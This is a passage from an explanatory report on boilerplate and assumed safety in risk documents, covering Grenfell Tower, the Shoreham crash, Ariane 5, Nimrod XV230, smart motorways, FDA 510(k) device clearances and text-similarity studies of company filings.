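Anyone who knows the building can easily spot a mention of a balcony that does not exist. An omitted hazard leaves no such clue, so it helps to look at what Stokes had to examine.

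His written brief required him to concentrate on the building's compartmentation, meaning the walls, floors and doors that should confine a fire to one flat. It also covered escape routes, alarms, firefighting equipment, the TMO's management of fire safety, and whether the building as a whole was fit for purpose in relation to fire. On one reading of the law, he had to consider only the common parts, such as the lift lobbies, the staircase and both sides of the flats' front doors. His usual inspection was mainly visual.

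Nobody expressly told Stokes to examine the external walls, and the national guidance for blocks of flats suggested doing so only if he had reason to think they might affect compartmentation. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors covered the tower with combustible cladding, and in 2017 the fire spread up it. The TMO never appointed Stokes to advise on the refurbishment, though he gave occasional advice on parts of it, such as the smoke vents and lifts. Apps reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 37* that the inquiry's lawyers also questioned him about advice he had given on the cladding.

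The most important hazard, the cladding, was therefore outside both the instructions and the guidance, at least as people commonly read them. Stokes might not have looked at it even if he had written every word from scratch. A more curious assessor might have asked about it anyway, because the brief included the building's general fitness for purpose and the refurbishment had changed the whole exterior. Still, the copied text about balconies is poor evidence that he missed the cladding because of copying.

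Copying may have mattered more in the more routine parts of the assessments. At a meeting in September 2010, Wray gave Stokes general information that was not specific to any building, and he used it to fill in assessments for several. The inquiry found that he never asked for an updated version in the next seven years. His assessments would therefore have missed any later changes in the TMO's arrangements unless he learned of them elsewhere.

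Stokes similarly assumed that no residents would need help to escape if the TMO did not tell him about any. Barker reported in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 36*, for the magazine Inside Housing, that Stokes identified only two disabled residents in seven years, across about 9,000 homes. Neither lived in Grenfell Tower. Many of those who died there had difficulty moving around, and some of them lived on high floors.

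Stokes's brief included the front doors of the flats, and his assessments missed a serious problem with them. These doors need a device that closes them automatically, so that a resident who flees a fire does not leave the way open for smoke. According to Barker, at least 64% of these doors did not have a working closer on the night of the fire. Stokes had identified one missing or faulty closer in his last four assessments. He checked a sample of doors by knocking to see who would let him in. Lawyers at the inquiry suggested to him that this was inadequate, but he disagreed and pointed out that a closer might fail two days after he had inspected it. That is true of any one door, but it does not explain why he found so few faults in four assessments.

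These failures had more to do with poor inspection than with copied wording. Stokes had not established how many closers were broken or asked who would need help, so a newly written paragraph would have been no more accurate than a copied one. The copied text shows how little attention he and the TMO paid to the assessments, but the inquiry did not show that the copying itself made the fire worse.

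An earlier assessment of the same building suggests that supervision helped Stokes find more problems. In September 2009 he assessed the tower as a subcontractor for a firm called Salvus, where a senior colleague reviewed his work at least twice. That assessment identified 51 defects, 19 of which the firm classed as breaches of the law. Working alone in December 2010, he identified 23 risks or hazards. The TMO may have repaired some of the defects by then, and the two documents may not have counted problems in the same way. But the inquiry found no sign that he ever checked whether the 19 breaches had been fixed.

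The TMO could have arranged the same kind of review. Its invitation to bidders required the assessor to have a quality management system, but it did not hold Stokes to this. Wray knew that official guidance recommended auditing a programme of fire risk assessments, but she told the inquiry that she had not found the time. She was partly reassured because the London Fire Brigade had asked questions about some of the assessments, and she expected it to raise any problems quickly. The TMO, the borough and the fire brigade had also approved the template Stokes used, but they could not know from a blank form whether he would fill it in correctly.

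The fire brigade did raise problems. On 12 October 2015 it sent the TMO a formal notice about Adair Tower, another of its blocks. The notice recorded a flat door with no self-closer, although Stokes had written in his assessment that the doors had them. A fire broke out in the block less than three weeks later. Over the following months, a brigade officer told the TMO that Stokes's assessments of Adair Tower and a second block were inadequate and that he made statements he could not support.

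The TMO's executives did not pass these criticisms on to its board. In June 2016 they reported that suitable and sufficient fire risk assessments were in place. That month, Stokes submitted his last assessment of Grenfell Tower, which still mentioned the pigeon netting.

### The Shoreham Airshow risk assessment

On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter, a former military jet, crashed onto the A27 main road during a display at Shoreham Airport, killing 11 road users and bystanders. The flying display director, who was responsible for the safe conduct of the display, had written a risk assessment for the flying. He was an experienced display pilot and a former head of the general aviation department at the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the regulator that issued permission for the show.

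The Shoreham risk assessment listed the danger to the road, unlike the copied hazard list in the worked example, which omitted the most dangerous hazards. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2016) reproduced the assessment's ten hazards in an interim bulletin. They included a crash outside the airfield boundary, the location of the road and nearby built-up areas, and people gathering on the A27. The director rated each hazard's probability and severity, then used a table to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

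But the assessment did not distinguish between the aircraft in the show, which posed different dangers, or specify where each hazard would arise or who would be exposed to it. The director could not have worked this out for the Hunter, because he did not know which manoeuvres its pilot intended to fly or over what ground. The assessment listed the hazard in general terms but omitted what made it serious at Shoreham, which was that the Hunter, a fast jet, would be doing aerobatics near a busy road that the organisers did not control.

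The organisers had some warning of this from the 2014 show, in which the same jet had taken part. The AAIB studied video and radar data from that show. According to *Shoreham*, an article in the British flying magazine FLYER, the pilot flew most of his aerobatics away from the airfield, over places open to the public. He crossed residential areas several times and flew over the centre of Lancing while banked at more than 90 degrees. The jet's permit did not allow flights over congested areas, but nobody told him to stop. The investigators concluded that the organisers had either not noticed the breaches or not understood them.

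The AAIB had also tried to fix the problem of unknown manoeuvres years before. After a Hawker Hurricane accident at Shoreham in 2007, it recommended that pilots give organisers the exact sequence of manoeuvres in advance. The CAA accepted this and promised to require "details of manoeuvres" in its guide for air displays, but the published guide referred instead to "pilot display programmes", which it did not define. When the AAIB asked the CAA and the Shoreham director what the phrase meant, they gave different answers, and neither mentioned a sequence of manoeuvres.

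After the 2015 crash, the AAIB asked the Health and Safety Laboratory, a government research body, to review the risk assessment. The reviewers found "a number of deficiencies" in how it addressed risks to the public. They were not sure that the people who wrote it had fully understood what a risk assessment was for. They also considered the assessments for the 2013 and 2014 shows, but did not compare them with those of other air displays.

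The AAIB bulletin does not report that anyone carried text over from the 2013 or 2014 assessment, so the 2015 document is more accurately called generic than copied. The nearest thing to evidence of reuse comes from after the accident, when the same director applied to run two more displays. The AAIB found that his risk assessments for them were "not materially different" from the one for Shoreham. A document that needs hardly any changes for another airfield cannot have contained much about the first one. The CAA permitted both shows, and the director took this as confirmation that the assessments were fit for purpose.

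His confidence had little basis, because before the crash the CAA did not ask organisers for risk assessments or hazard logs, either when they applied or when it inspected a show. Its permissions specified how close aircraft could fly to paying spectators but not to anyone else, and everyone who died at Shoreham was outside the show. The omission was odd because the CAA's own order of priorities put uninvolved members of the public above spectators.

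The summary of the AAIB's final report, *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 1/2017* (2017), describes how the parties wrongly relied on one another to manage the risk. The CAA believed that the organisers owned the risk. The organisers believed that the CAA would not have given permission unless it was satisfied that the event was safe. The pilots who flew for the Hunter jet's operator thought the organisers had obtained approval to fly over congested areas, while the organisers thought the operator or the pilot was responsible for flying a display that suited the site. Nobody had considered all the hazards of the Hunter's display.

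The investigators found that the aircraft crashed because the pilot entered a looping manoeuvre too slowly and with too little thrust, reached the top too low to complete it, and did not break off. A better risk assessment might not have prevented the crash, but it should have dealt with two contributory factors the AAIB listed. The manoeuvre took place above an area open to the public, and there were no provisions to limit the harm if an aircraft crashed in an area the organisers did not control. If the director had known the planned manoeuvres and plotted them on a map, he could have asked the pilot to fly them somewhere else.

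Of the three cases, Shoreham therefore has the strongest link between a poor risk document and the harm that followed, even though it has the weakest evidence of copying. A risk document can omit a site's hazards even when the director writes a new one for every show.

The CAA's first response to the crash had some of the same weakness. Within two days, its staff began an extra check of every display for major roads and other infrastructure near the display area. They worked from maps and information that the organisers supplied, and did not visit the sites. Where they found a major road close by, their standard remedy was for organisers to manage the traffic actively to prevent congestion. The AAIB pointed out that Shoreham had already had traffic management on the day of the crash. After a further review by the Health and Safety Laboratory, the CAA published new guidance on risk assessment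 in February 2017. It also made risk assessment part of a new accreditation process for display directors.

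## What happens when an earlier system's safety record is used to clear a changed one?

Comparison arguments often rely on an earlier system's good safety record and need not copy any text. That record covers only the conditions in which people ran the earlier system. Relying on such a record contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket and of Nimrod XV230, an RAF aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan. The evidence of harm from this practice is less certain for England's smart motorways and for medical devices in the United States.

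### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. It swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The fault was in guidance software that had never failed in this way on the previous model, Ariane 4. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reports the findings of the inquiry board he chaired.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

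Before launch, each unit has to determine which way is down and which way is north. This process, called alignment, works only while the rocket is standing still, because after takeoff the software treats the rocket's movement as sensor error.

On Ariane 4, engineers let alignment run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that if controllers halted the countdown in the last few seconds, they could restart it quickly instead of having to wait 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change something that worked well.

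During alignment, the software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and the unit would shut down unless the programmers had protected that conversion.

The engineers found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's load within 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety.

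On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias did stay within the limit, with room to spare. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal speed built up five times as fast. The failure then took only a few seconds:

1. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number became too large and the standby unit shut down.
2. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
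3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a change of direction that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

Alignment would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the units failed.

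The standby unit did not help because it ran the same software. Engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults, where one unit breaks and the other still works, but a mistake in the software affects both units at once.

The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the three unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test for it. The supplier's other tests were rigorous, and some went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5. According to the board, a ground test with simulated signals for the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

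Engineers could also have found the problem in their simulations of the whole flight. They had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified and partly because the test equipment could not produce precise enough signals. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for a different rocket.

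More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem. The horizontal bias could not reach the limit on that rocket's path, so its flights would have gone equally well whether or not the software was safe for Ariane 5. The board also found that nobody had fully analysed what values the bias might take after lift-off when they first decided to leave it unprotected, so the engineers had not properly established why Ariane 4 was safe in this respect.

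Lions praised the programme's documents as complete and traceable. But the source code did not give the reason for leaving three variables unprotected, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find that reason among so many documents. The board recommended that engineers search the flight software for unstated assumptions, include the flight path in specifications and tests, and switch off alignment at lift-off.

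The evidence on the cause is unusually strong because investigators recovered both units and read their memories, and engineers reproduced the failure in a simulation of the actual flight.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the de Havilland Comet. XV230 was the first to enter service with the RAF, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, and 11 minutes later the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

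The fire started beside a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to JPT's *Risk management*, the duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a compartment where leaking fuel could collect. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent inquiry published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later said in a speech to nuclear engineers that fuel could have touched pipes at 400 degrees at any time (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic system for putting out a fire.

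This hazard had developed over about 20 years. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected it to a cooling system in about 1979, then fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies design flaws at all three stages. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, although it could have come from a leaking coupling.

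By 2006 the Nimrod had a safety case, which regulations had required for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and, according to Aerossurance, cost £400,000.

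The safety case listed the hazard of fuel meeting the hot duct as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant that nobody had properly assessed it. The company had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose the extent of this unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004.

The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader later told an inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he admitted that the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action.

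QinetiQ could have questioned the rating but signed it off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Nimrod crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, could have questioned it too, but they had not helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. The Nimrod is more an example of assumed safety than of copied text. He also criticised the repetitive format of military safety cases in general, but in the Nimrod's case he mainly blamed complacency, rushed work and poor checking.

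The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft and its use had changed. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, the Nimrod had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 15 years. The RAF had also been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and kept postponing its retirement. Much of the good record therefore dated from when the aircraft were younger, less heavily used and not yet fitted with some of the equipment that probably contributed to the fire.

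Even for an unchanged aircraft, 30 years without a disaster would have been weak evidence against a rare one. Suppose a fleet has a one in 50 chance of a catastrophic fire each year. Its chance of avoiding one for 15 years is 0.98^15, or about 74%, and for 30 years it is about 55%. A clean 30-year record is therefore evidence that fires are not frequent, but it cannot rule out a one in 50 annual risk.

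The Nimrod's history also contained warnings. The fleet had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". But *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of the Nimrod Review, points out that managers did not monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. The RAF's own board of inquiry had earlier found that the ministry failed to fully recognise the risks of such leaks for about two decades, FlightGlobal reported.

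A flight on which fuel leaks but does not catch fire can be counted as a success or as a near miss. NASA made a similar choice about the foam that fell from the space shuttle's tank. If people count every flight without an explosion as a success, they become more confident as the leaks continue.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That isn't certain, but it is better supported than a similar claim about the Grenfell Tower assessments would be, because the hazard was already on the Nimrod's list and the people responsible only had to assess it properly and act on the result. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts and reorganisations at the ministry, and said the RAF would probably have stopped flying XV230 before 2006 if the Nimrod's replacement had arrived on time.

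### England's smart motorways

Smart motorways use electronic signs and the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the edge of the road, to carry more traffic. They grew out of a pilot scheme that opened on the M42 in 2006. Edmund King, president of the motoring organisation the AA, told the House of Commons Transport Committee that drivers in the pilot could use the hard shoulder as an ordinary lane only when the road was busy. He said the pilot also had overhead signs and, about every 500 metres, emergency refuge areas where drivers who had broken down could stop clear of the traffic.

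Highway planners later adopted all-lane running, which turned the hard shoulder into a permanent traffic lane, and they put the refuges further apart. On the M42, a driver who broke down could stop on the hard shoulder at quiet times and had a refuge nearby at busy times. Drivers on the later roads never had a hard shoulder and might have to travel much further to a refuge.

In *Smart motorway rollout paused* (2022), the AA said the pilot had worked quite well because its refuges were close together. If the AA was right, planners could not use the pilot's good results to show that roads with fewer refuges would be safe too.

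Sarah Simpson, another witness, told the House of Commons committee that planners had used the roads' good record in a similar way. She cited a 2011 national infrastructure plan and a 2012 document on refuge spacing. She said the 2012 document argued that because smart motorways were "very safe", designers had an opportunity to make them less safe and save money.

This is one critic's summary, but if it is accurate, the planners thought they had safety to spare and decided to give some of it up, rather than simply overlooking the hazard. They could not tell from the M42's results how much safety they would lose, because nobody had tried the new design on the M42.

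The Transport Committee published its report on smart motorways in November 2021. In its summary, *Pause Smart Motorway roll-out until safety can be delivered and assured*, the committee noted that motorway designs could change without any independent body checking that they were safe. It wanted the Office of Rail and Road to check them, as the Office already did for railways. It also asked the government to add refuges to existing all-lane-running roads.

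The committee thought there was too little experience of the new design to judge it. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *The roll-out and safety of smart motorways* reports that five years of safety data existed for only 29 of the 141 miles of all-lane-running motorway introduced before 2020. The committee wanted the government to stop opening more until it had five years of data for the other 112 miles.

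In its January 2022 response, which the committee published in *Rollout and safety of smart motorways* (2022), the government maintained that smart motorways had the lowest death rates of any roads in the country, based on the available data. But it paused the roll-out while it collected more. According to the AA, it also promised 150 new refuges and accepted that refuges should be no more than three-quarters of a mile (about 1,200 metres) apart wherever physically possible. That is still more than twice the spacing on the M42.

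A low overall death rate does not show whether stopped vehicles are in more danger. Suppose an ordinary motorway has ten deaths a year, two of them in collisions with stopped vehicles. After conversion to a smart motorway, total deaths fall to eight a year, but deaths in collisions with stopped vehicles double to four. The AA was worried about this hazard because 38% of breakdowns on smart motorways happened in lanes open to traffic.

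The committee did not recommend bringing back the hard shoulder everywhere. According to *Transport Select Committee report on smart motorways*, from CIHT, a professional body for transport engineers, the committee was not convinced that this would improve safety and thought it might kill or seriously injure more people. The evidence therefore does not show that all-lane-running roads are more dangerous overall than ordinary motorways. If the planners made a mistake, it was relying on results from a different design before they had enough from the new one.

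### Medical devices and their predecessors

In the United States, the law provides for comparison arguments for medical devices. To get a new device cleared under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedure known as 510(k), a company must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to at least one device already legally on the market. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) explains that the earlier device, called the predicate, must have a similar intended use.

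Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market this way. They include infusion pumps, artificial joints and scalpels, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, a press report reposted by the National Center for Health Research. Premarket approval, a stricter procedure, is more like the FDA's review of a new medicine.

A company can use a predicate even if that predicate has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, for devices that are likely to cause serious harm or death. If the old device had a faulty design, accurately showing that the new one closely resembles it can be a reason for concern, because the new one is more likely to have the same fault.

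In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined all 156 devices that the FDA had cleared under 510(k) and that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall.

Companies had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. For 50 of those 104, at least one of the newer devices later had a Class I recall too.

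To measure the danger of a recalled predicate, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with devices whose predicates were similar but had no such recall. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects statistical uncertainty, ran from 3.6 to 11.4, so even the low end is a large difference. The percentages above do not measure this danger, because they describe devices selected for already having had a serious recall.

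Inherited faults may not explain all of the difference. Some kinds of device are more dangerous or harder to make, and would have more recalls in every generation. Matching similar devices reduces this problem but may not remove it. A recall might also concern a bad batch or a mistake in the instructions, which a new device would not inherit. Kadakia and colleagues counted recalls but did not establish that the old and new devices had the same defect.

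The risk for any one device may also be low. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers devices from 2008 to 2017, estimated that 0.9% of 510(k) devices had a Class I recall within nine years. If the comparison group had a similar rate, a risk 6.4 times as high would be about 6%, and most devices with a recalled predicate would go nine years without a Class I recall. But 6% is high given that the manufacturer and the FDA could have found the predicate's recall in the FDA's own records.

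A full review might not prevent these recalls either. Devices with premarket approval had a 5.8% chance of a Class I recall within nine years, more than six times the rate for 510(k) devices. Premarket approval probably does not cause this difference, since the FDA reserves it mainly for riskier devices. But the figures cannot show that more devices should go through premarket approval.

A later study of 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval is also discouraging. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that Mooghali and colleagues examined whether features of the devices, and of the studies behind them, were associated with later recalls. Most had no significant association. The researchers concluded that regulators need to monitor devices closely once patients are using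 them.

Equivalence becomes harder to judge when companies compare each new device with the one before it. Each device may closely resemble its predicate, but the latest may still differ a great deal from the first. Fenelon and colleagues had the same difficulty with repeated small changes to software.

Surgical mesh, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, has very long chains of this kind. For *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018), researchers traced how meshes depended on earlier ones and found 11 that each had more than 100 descendants. They then looked for the original evidence in the FDA's public records:

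| Meshes | Evidence in the FDA's public records |
|---|---|
| 2 | None, because the meshes were on sale before the 1976 law on medical devices |
| 6 | None, because the required summary was missing |
| 3 | A mention of laboratory tests, without details or results |

The researchers found no clinical data for any of the 11. The companies may have had unpublished evidence, and surgeons had used some of these meshes for decades. But an outside reviewer who traced the comparisons back to the start would not have found the evidence meant to support them.

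The FDA also uses this procedure for devices that contain AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of these devices were uncommon, but tended to come soon after clearance and mostly involved products that nobody had validated in clinical studies. The paper suggested that the 510(k) procedure may overlook early failures of AI, and that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the company provides more data.

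### Would a longer record have helped?

In all four cases, people could have noticed the important difference or warning without new science. The engineers knew Ariane 5's flight path, and the ministry knew the Nimrod now refuelled in the air. Highway planners chose the distance between refuges themselves, and the FDA keeps its own list of recalls. But a good record or a legal rule allowed people to go ahead without asking whether the difference mattered.

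These cases needed different kinds of evidence. For Ariane 5, one test using the new flight path would have been enough, while more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped. More years of flying the Nimrod would eventually have revealed the hazard, but only through an accident, so the RAF needed to study the leaks and duct failures it already had on record. For smart motorways, results from the later roads would have been much more useful than further results from the M42. With medical devices, the warning was already in the predicate's record, but the rules still let companies use that predicate.

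These cases cannot show how often comparison arguments fail. Investigators studied Ariane 5 and the Nimrod because they had crashed, and Kadakia and colleagues began with devices that already had serious recalls. When an engineer argues correctly that a new system is as safe as an old one, there is usually no accident to investigate.

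## How common is boilerplate in safety and compliance documents, and why does it persist?

Nobody has measured how much of the text in safety documents is boilerplate. People who have read many of them describe generic and repeated text as routine, but they seldom counted it. Researchers have counted it in company reports, because American companies must file these publicly every year and a computer can compare one year's text with the next. Repetition is clearly normal in both kinds of document, but we know much less about how often it hides a hazard.

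### Reviews of many safety documents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sees risk assessments from many industries. In 2003 it published *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, in which its research body, the Health and Safety Laboratory, collected recurring mistakes. The researchers searched the literature for earlier critiques, summarised how HSE's divisions judge assessments, and used 26 case studies to contrast good practice with the mistakes.

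One mistake is to use a generic assessment when a site needs its own. A company with 200 similar shops can reasonably use one assessment of shelf-stacking for all of them. But if staff at one shop have to wheel deliveries across a busy road, the shared assessment may not cover that hazard.

Other mistakes on the list make a generic assessment more likely or its gaps harder to notice. Some employers use consultants badly or leave out the staff who know the job. Some carry out an assessment to justify a decision they have already made, and some do nothing with the results.

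The researchers chose their case studies to teach lessons, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of British risk assessments are generic. The case studies do show that the regulator considered the problem familiar enough to warn employers about it.

The problem was still familiar more than 20 years later. In *Risk assessment the common pitfalls and how to avoid them*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British charity, complains that an annual review too often means updating the company logo and changing the date. It also warns against vague instructions such as "use appropriate equipment". For a water temperature check, it recommends naming the thermometer, saying where to get it, and requiring the cold tap to reach 20 degrees or below within two minutes. An author needs to know something about the site to write instructions this precise, but can copy the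 vague one into any document without being wrong.

### Haddon-Cave's criticisms of military safety cases

After investigating the loss of the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of British military safety cases in general. Several of these can make a safety case generic even when nobody copies text from another one.

He thought people wrote safety cases only to comply with the rules, and the documents tended to follow a "repetitive, mechanical format which amounts to no more than a secretarial exercise". Secretaries at consulting firms had in fact prepared some of them. The documents were also too long, often because a thick report helped a consultant justify the invoice. A long document gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could easily miss the few that mattered.

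The military's project teams routinely hired outside consultants to write the documents. According to Haddon-Cave, these consultants had little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the equipment, and some may never have seen the type of aircraft or vehicle they were writing about. The crews and maintenance staff, who did have that knowledge, contributed little or nothing. After the Nimrod accident, the commander of the RAF's Air Command said that any review of the aircraft's safety case must involve air and ground crews, who knew most about how the RAF flew it and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

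This division of work makes context-specific hazards especially easy to miss. A mechanic may be the only person who knows that a pipe keeps leaking, and a consultant following the standard format has no particular reason to ask.

Haddon-Cave also criticised the safety cases for older equipment, comparing them to archaeology. The people who wrote them searched through design papers from decades earlier and assessed the equipment as designed, ignoring how age and wear had changed it.

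His list is good evidence that these faults existed, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because he used words such as "routinely", "often" and "tend to" and gave no counts. He also began with a fatal accident in which the safety case had failed badly, which may have affected how he saw other safety cases.

### Similar evidence from the railways

Some of the same complaints had come up earlier in the rail industry. In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, heard evidence about the safety cases that railway companies had to write, and Haddon-Cave later quoted some of it.

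Brown, a senior railway inspector, told the inquiry that he knew from personal experience that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". He thought the process would work only if companies did it themselves and involved everyone concerned. Entec, a consultancy that Cullen had asked for a report, argued that employees who helped write a safety case would feel it was theirs and be more committed to it. Several senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

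Cullen himself saw a tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic. He did not think a safety case needed to contain a detailed assessment of every risk, as long as it explained the methods and included references to the details. This would make the document shorter, but reviewers would rely more on somebody having done the detailed work properly.

The agreement between the two inquiries is reassuring, but they were not fully independent. Cullen helped Haddon-Cave's team, and Haddon-Cave chose which railway evidence to quote. Still, the railway witnesses spoke several years before the Nimrod caught fire, so that accident cannot have shaped their views.

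Defenders of safety cases think critics rely too much on the Nimrod example. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* is a reply to a critique by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Wilkinson thought her paper was unbalanced because it gave much more space to one well-known failure than it gave to other commentators and researchers. He also argued that published data, including figures from the North Sea, did not support one of her statements about offshore oil and gas.

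Wilkinson's objection is fair and also applies to Haddon-Cave's list, but it doesn't show that most safety cases are good. Sujan et al. (2016) note that studies have found little evidence either way on how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

### What computers can measure in company reports

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file an annual report that includes a section on the risks they face. Like a safety case, the report goes to a regulator, and its writers usually start from an earlier version. Many thousands of these reports exist in a standard form, so researchers can measure repetition directly.

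Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones. They used four measures of how similar two texts are. One of the simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

similarity = words in both texts ÷ words in at least one text

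Suppose a company wrote "pump failures may harm patients" one year and "pump failures have harmed patients" the next. The two sentences share three words (pump, failures and patients) and contain seven different words in total, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. An unchanged sentence would have a similarity of 1.

The economists then found that shares in companies that had changed their reports very little later did better than shares in companies that had changed them a lot. An investor who bought shares in the first group and bet against the second would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk would predict. Changes to the section on risks and to text about lawsuits or senior executives were especially informative. Share prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not noticed the changes.

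One of the paper's examples is Baxter International, a healthcare company whose February 2010 annual report included new text about regulators' concerns over one of its infusion pumps. That spring, the FDA ordered the company to recall the pumps. Someone reading only that report might have skimmed over the text as more legal caution, but comparing it with the previous year's report would have shown that the text was new.

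These results complicate the case against boilerplate. Repeated text was, on average, a good sign, apparently because companies tended to rewrite their reports when something had gone wrong. The repetition also helped readers who compared the reports, since a changed passage was easier to spot among hundreds of unchanged ones.

Readers can take unchanged text as a sign that the facts haven't changed only if authors update it when they do. American companies have a strong reason to update theirs, because shareholders can sue them for hiding a serious problem. The author of a workplace risk assessment may have no comparable reason. At Grenfell Tower, Carl Stokes kept a passage about pigeon netting that had never been true of the building, so a reader could not have inferred anything from its staying the same.

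Measures of similarity can also miss differences that affect safety. "The platform is longer than the train" and "the train is longer than the platform" contain the same words, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. But passengers can safely leave every carriage only if the platform is longer. A measure that accounts for word order would detect the change but would not show that it was dangerous.

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how generic the risk sections of annual reports were. They used software to count specific details, such as dates, amounts of money, and the names of people, places and organisations, and divided the count by the total number of words. The warning "we depend on certain suppliers" scores zero, and naming the supplier and the share of parts it provides would raise the score.

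One study found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and that financial analysts were better able to judge how risky those companies were. Readers therefore seem to learn more from specific text than generic text, which fits RoSPA's advice about thermometers. However, a company that understands its risks well may also explain its business better in other ways, which could account for some of the effect.

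A specific statement may still be false, or true only of another place. The Gulf spill plans gave the name and telephone number of an expert who had died, and these would have counted as specific details. Software of this kind can pick out suspiciously vague documents, but somebody who knows the site has to check whether the details are right.

Neither study measured accidents. A share price can fall after a lawsuit, a lost customer or a bad investment, and a hazard that kills workers may hardly affect a large company's share price. The studies are useful mainly because they show that researchers can measure repetition and vagueness in thousands of documents and compare the results with later events. Nobody has done this on a similar scale for safety cases, many of which are confidential.

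### Documents that allow work to start

People have complained about generic documents since at least the 1990s, so organisations must have reasons for continuing to produce them. The simplest reason is that a document can meet an organisation's needs without containing anything new about the hazards.

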